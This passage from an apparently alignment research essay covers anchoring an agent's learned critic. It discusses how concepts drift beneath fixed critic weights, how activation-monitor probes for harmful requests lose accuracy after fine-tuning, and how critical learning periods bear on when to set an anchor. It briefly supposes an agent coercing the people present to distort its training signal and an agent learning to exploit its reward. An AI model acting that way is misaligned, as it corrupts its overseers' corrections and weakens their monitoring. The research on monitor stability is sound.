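| Updating only when people are present | −1 | −2 |

Selective updating passes both the retention and correction tests here, while the anchor does only moderately well on retention and badly on correction. But this result assumes that the detector always works and that the signal is right whenever people are present. An agent that coerces the people in front of it would still get misleading signals.

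Selective updating can also preserve a mistake. Byrnes gives the example of someone who panics at the thought of spiders. The panic serves as evidence that spiders are frightening, so encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct it without carefully designed therapy. In the 2026 notes, he also withdraws part of his argument about compassion. He had linked limited updating with kindness, but he now thinks that limited updating by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. He thinks it matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the agent's belief that others are happy.

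### When concepts move beneath the critic

The critic takes the world model's internal state as input rather than observing the world directly. Because the world model keeps learning, the desires that the critic's weights represent can change even if the weights stay exactly the same.

Suppose the critic takes two numbers as input and has weights (1, 0), so it values the first and ignores the second. At first the world model represents "people are flourishing" as (1, 0) and "people say they are flourishing" as (0, 1). After more learning, these representations have moved to (0.5, 0.87) and (0.9, 0.4). The critic's value for flourishing has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and its value for the report has risen from 0 to 0.9. A penalty on changes to the critic's weights is still zero, because the weights haven't changed. Restoring the old values would require moving the weights to about (−0.69, 1.54),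 which the penalty would discourage.

Researchers have measured this kind of drift with probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property from a network's internal state, much as a critic estimates value. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The network still contained the information, and a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases.

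In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for harmful requests, private information and other safety-related properties in two language models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. After fine-tuning that trained a small set of added weights, about 43% of the fixed probes lost at least 0.05 AUC. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 of the failures on which Duan tried it, but realignment may not always be enough. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code, and the score still fell to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint.

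Other results show less movement. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions that represent individual concepts through 200 steps of PPO, and in the layer it examined most closely they turned by about 11 to 15 degrees. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed probes to 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the user's request, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning in every model, including models that now complied with most of the harmful ones. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. A critic's stability may therefore depend on where in the network it takes its input.

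Brains seem to have the same problem. According to *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a decoder fitted to activity in the parietal cortex on one day is less accurate on other days, and increasingly so as the gap grows. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* simulated a network whose inner layers drifted. The network kept performing well when its output weights continued to learn, but got worse when they were frozen.

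These results support anchoring the critic's outputs. Developers could store a set of situations with the critic's early values for them, run them through the current world model from time to time, and penalize any change in value. The critic's weights could then adjust as the concepts moved. This would not settle what the agent should want in situations unlike the stored ones, a problem Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. He argues that people can consult their social instincts again when they face something new, but an agent without such instincts has nothing similar to consult. Some readers replied that current language models already make good moral judgements about strange cases. Byrnes had anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that such cases are not really new to a model trained on an internet full of science fiction.

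### When to set the anchor

The anchor should be set after the critic has learned enough to be worth preserving but before it starts to exploit the reward. Experiments on image recognition suggest that timing can matter a great deal, though they concern perception rather than desires.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took their idea from cataracts in children, which can impair sight permanently if surgery comes too late. They trained networks on blurred photographs for a number of epochs (passes through the data) and then on sharp ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and the final error was up to three times as high. A fixed 40-epoch window of blur did the most harm if it began around epoch 30, and later windows had little effect.

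The total Fisher information in the weights rose steeply early in training and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in the same way. Once the information had fallen, the networks could no longer shift it between layers to make up for the early blur. This complicates the use of EWC, which treats weights with low Fisher information as free to change, because the total here was low when the network had become harder to reorganise.

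Networks that began training on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels soon recovered. If desires behave like labels, developers might be able to correct them late in training, while flaws in the concepts they depend on would be harder to repair. This is a guess by analogy that Achille and colleagues did not test.

Later work found critical periods in simpler systems (*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, 2023) and ways to reduce their effects. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) locates the periods by measuring how far each layer's weights have turned from their initial direction. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the blur experiment, then reset the learning rate to its high initial value when training switched to sharp photographs. This removed most of the lasting damage, so at least part of the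 damage came from a learning rate that had become too small.

Resetting the learning rate also changes the whole network more, which an anchor is meant to prevent. The reset may work less well for narrow flaws. When Pawlak corrupted only some of the image classes, the networks kept confusing those classes with others, and the errors were easy to miss because overall accuracy stayed high.

There may be no single right moment to set an anchor. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that each feature has its own critical period, which occurs whenever the feature forms during training, although the network in its experiment learned only one feature. If the same is true of desires, developers would have to set a separate anchor for each one, after the agent has understood the concept and before it has learned to exploit the reward attached to it.
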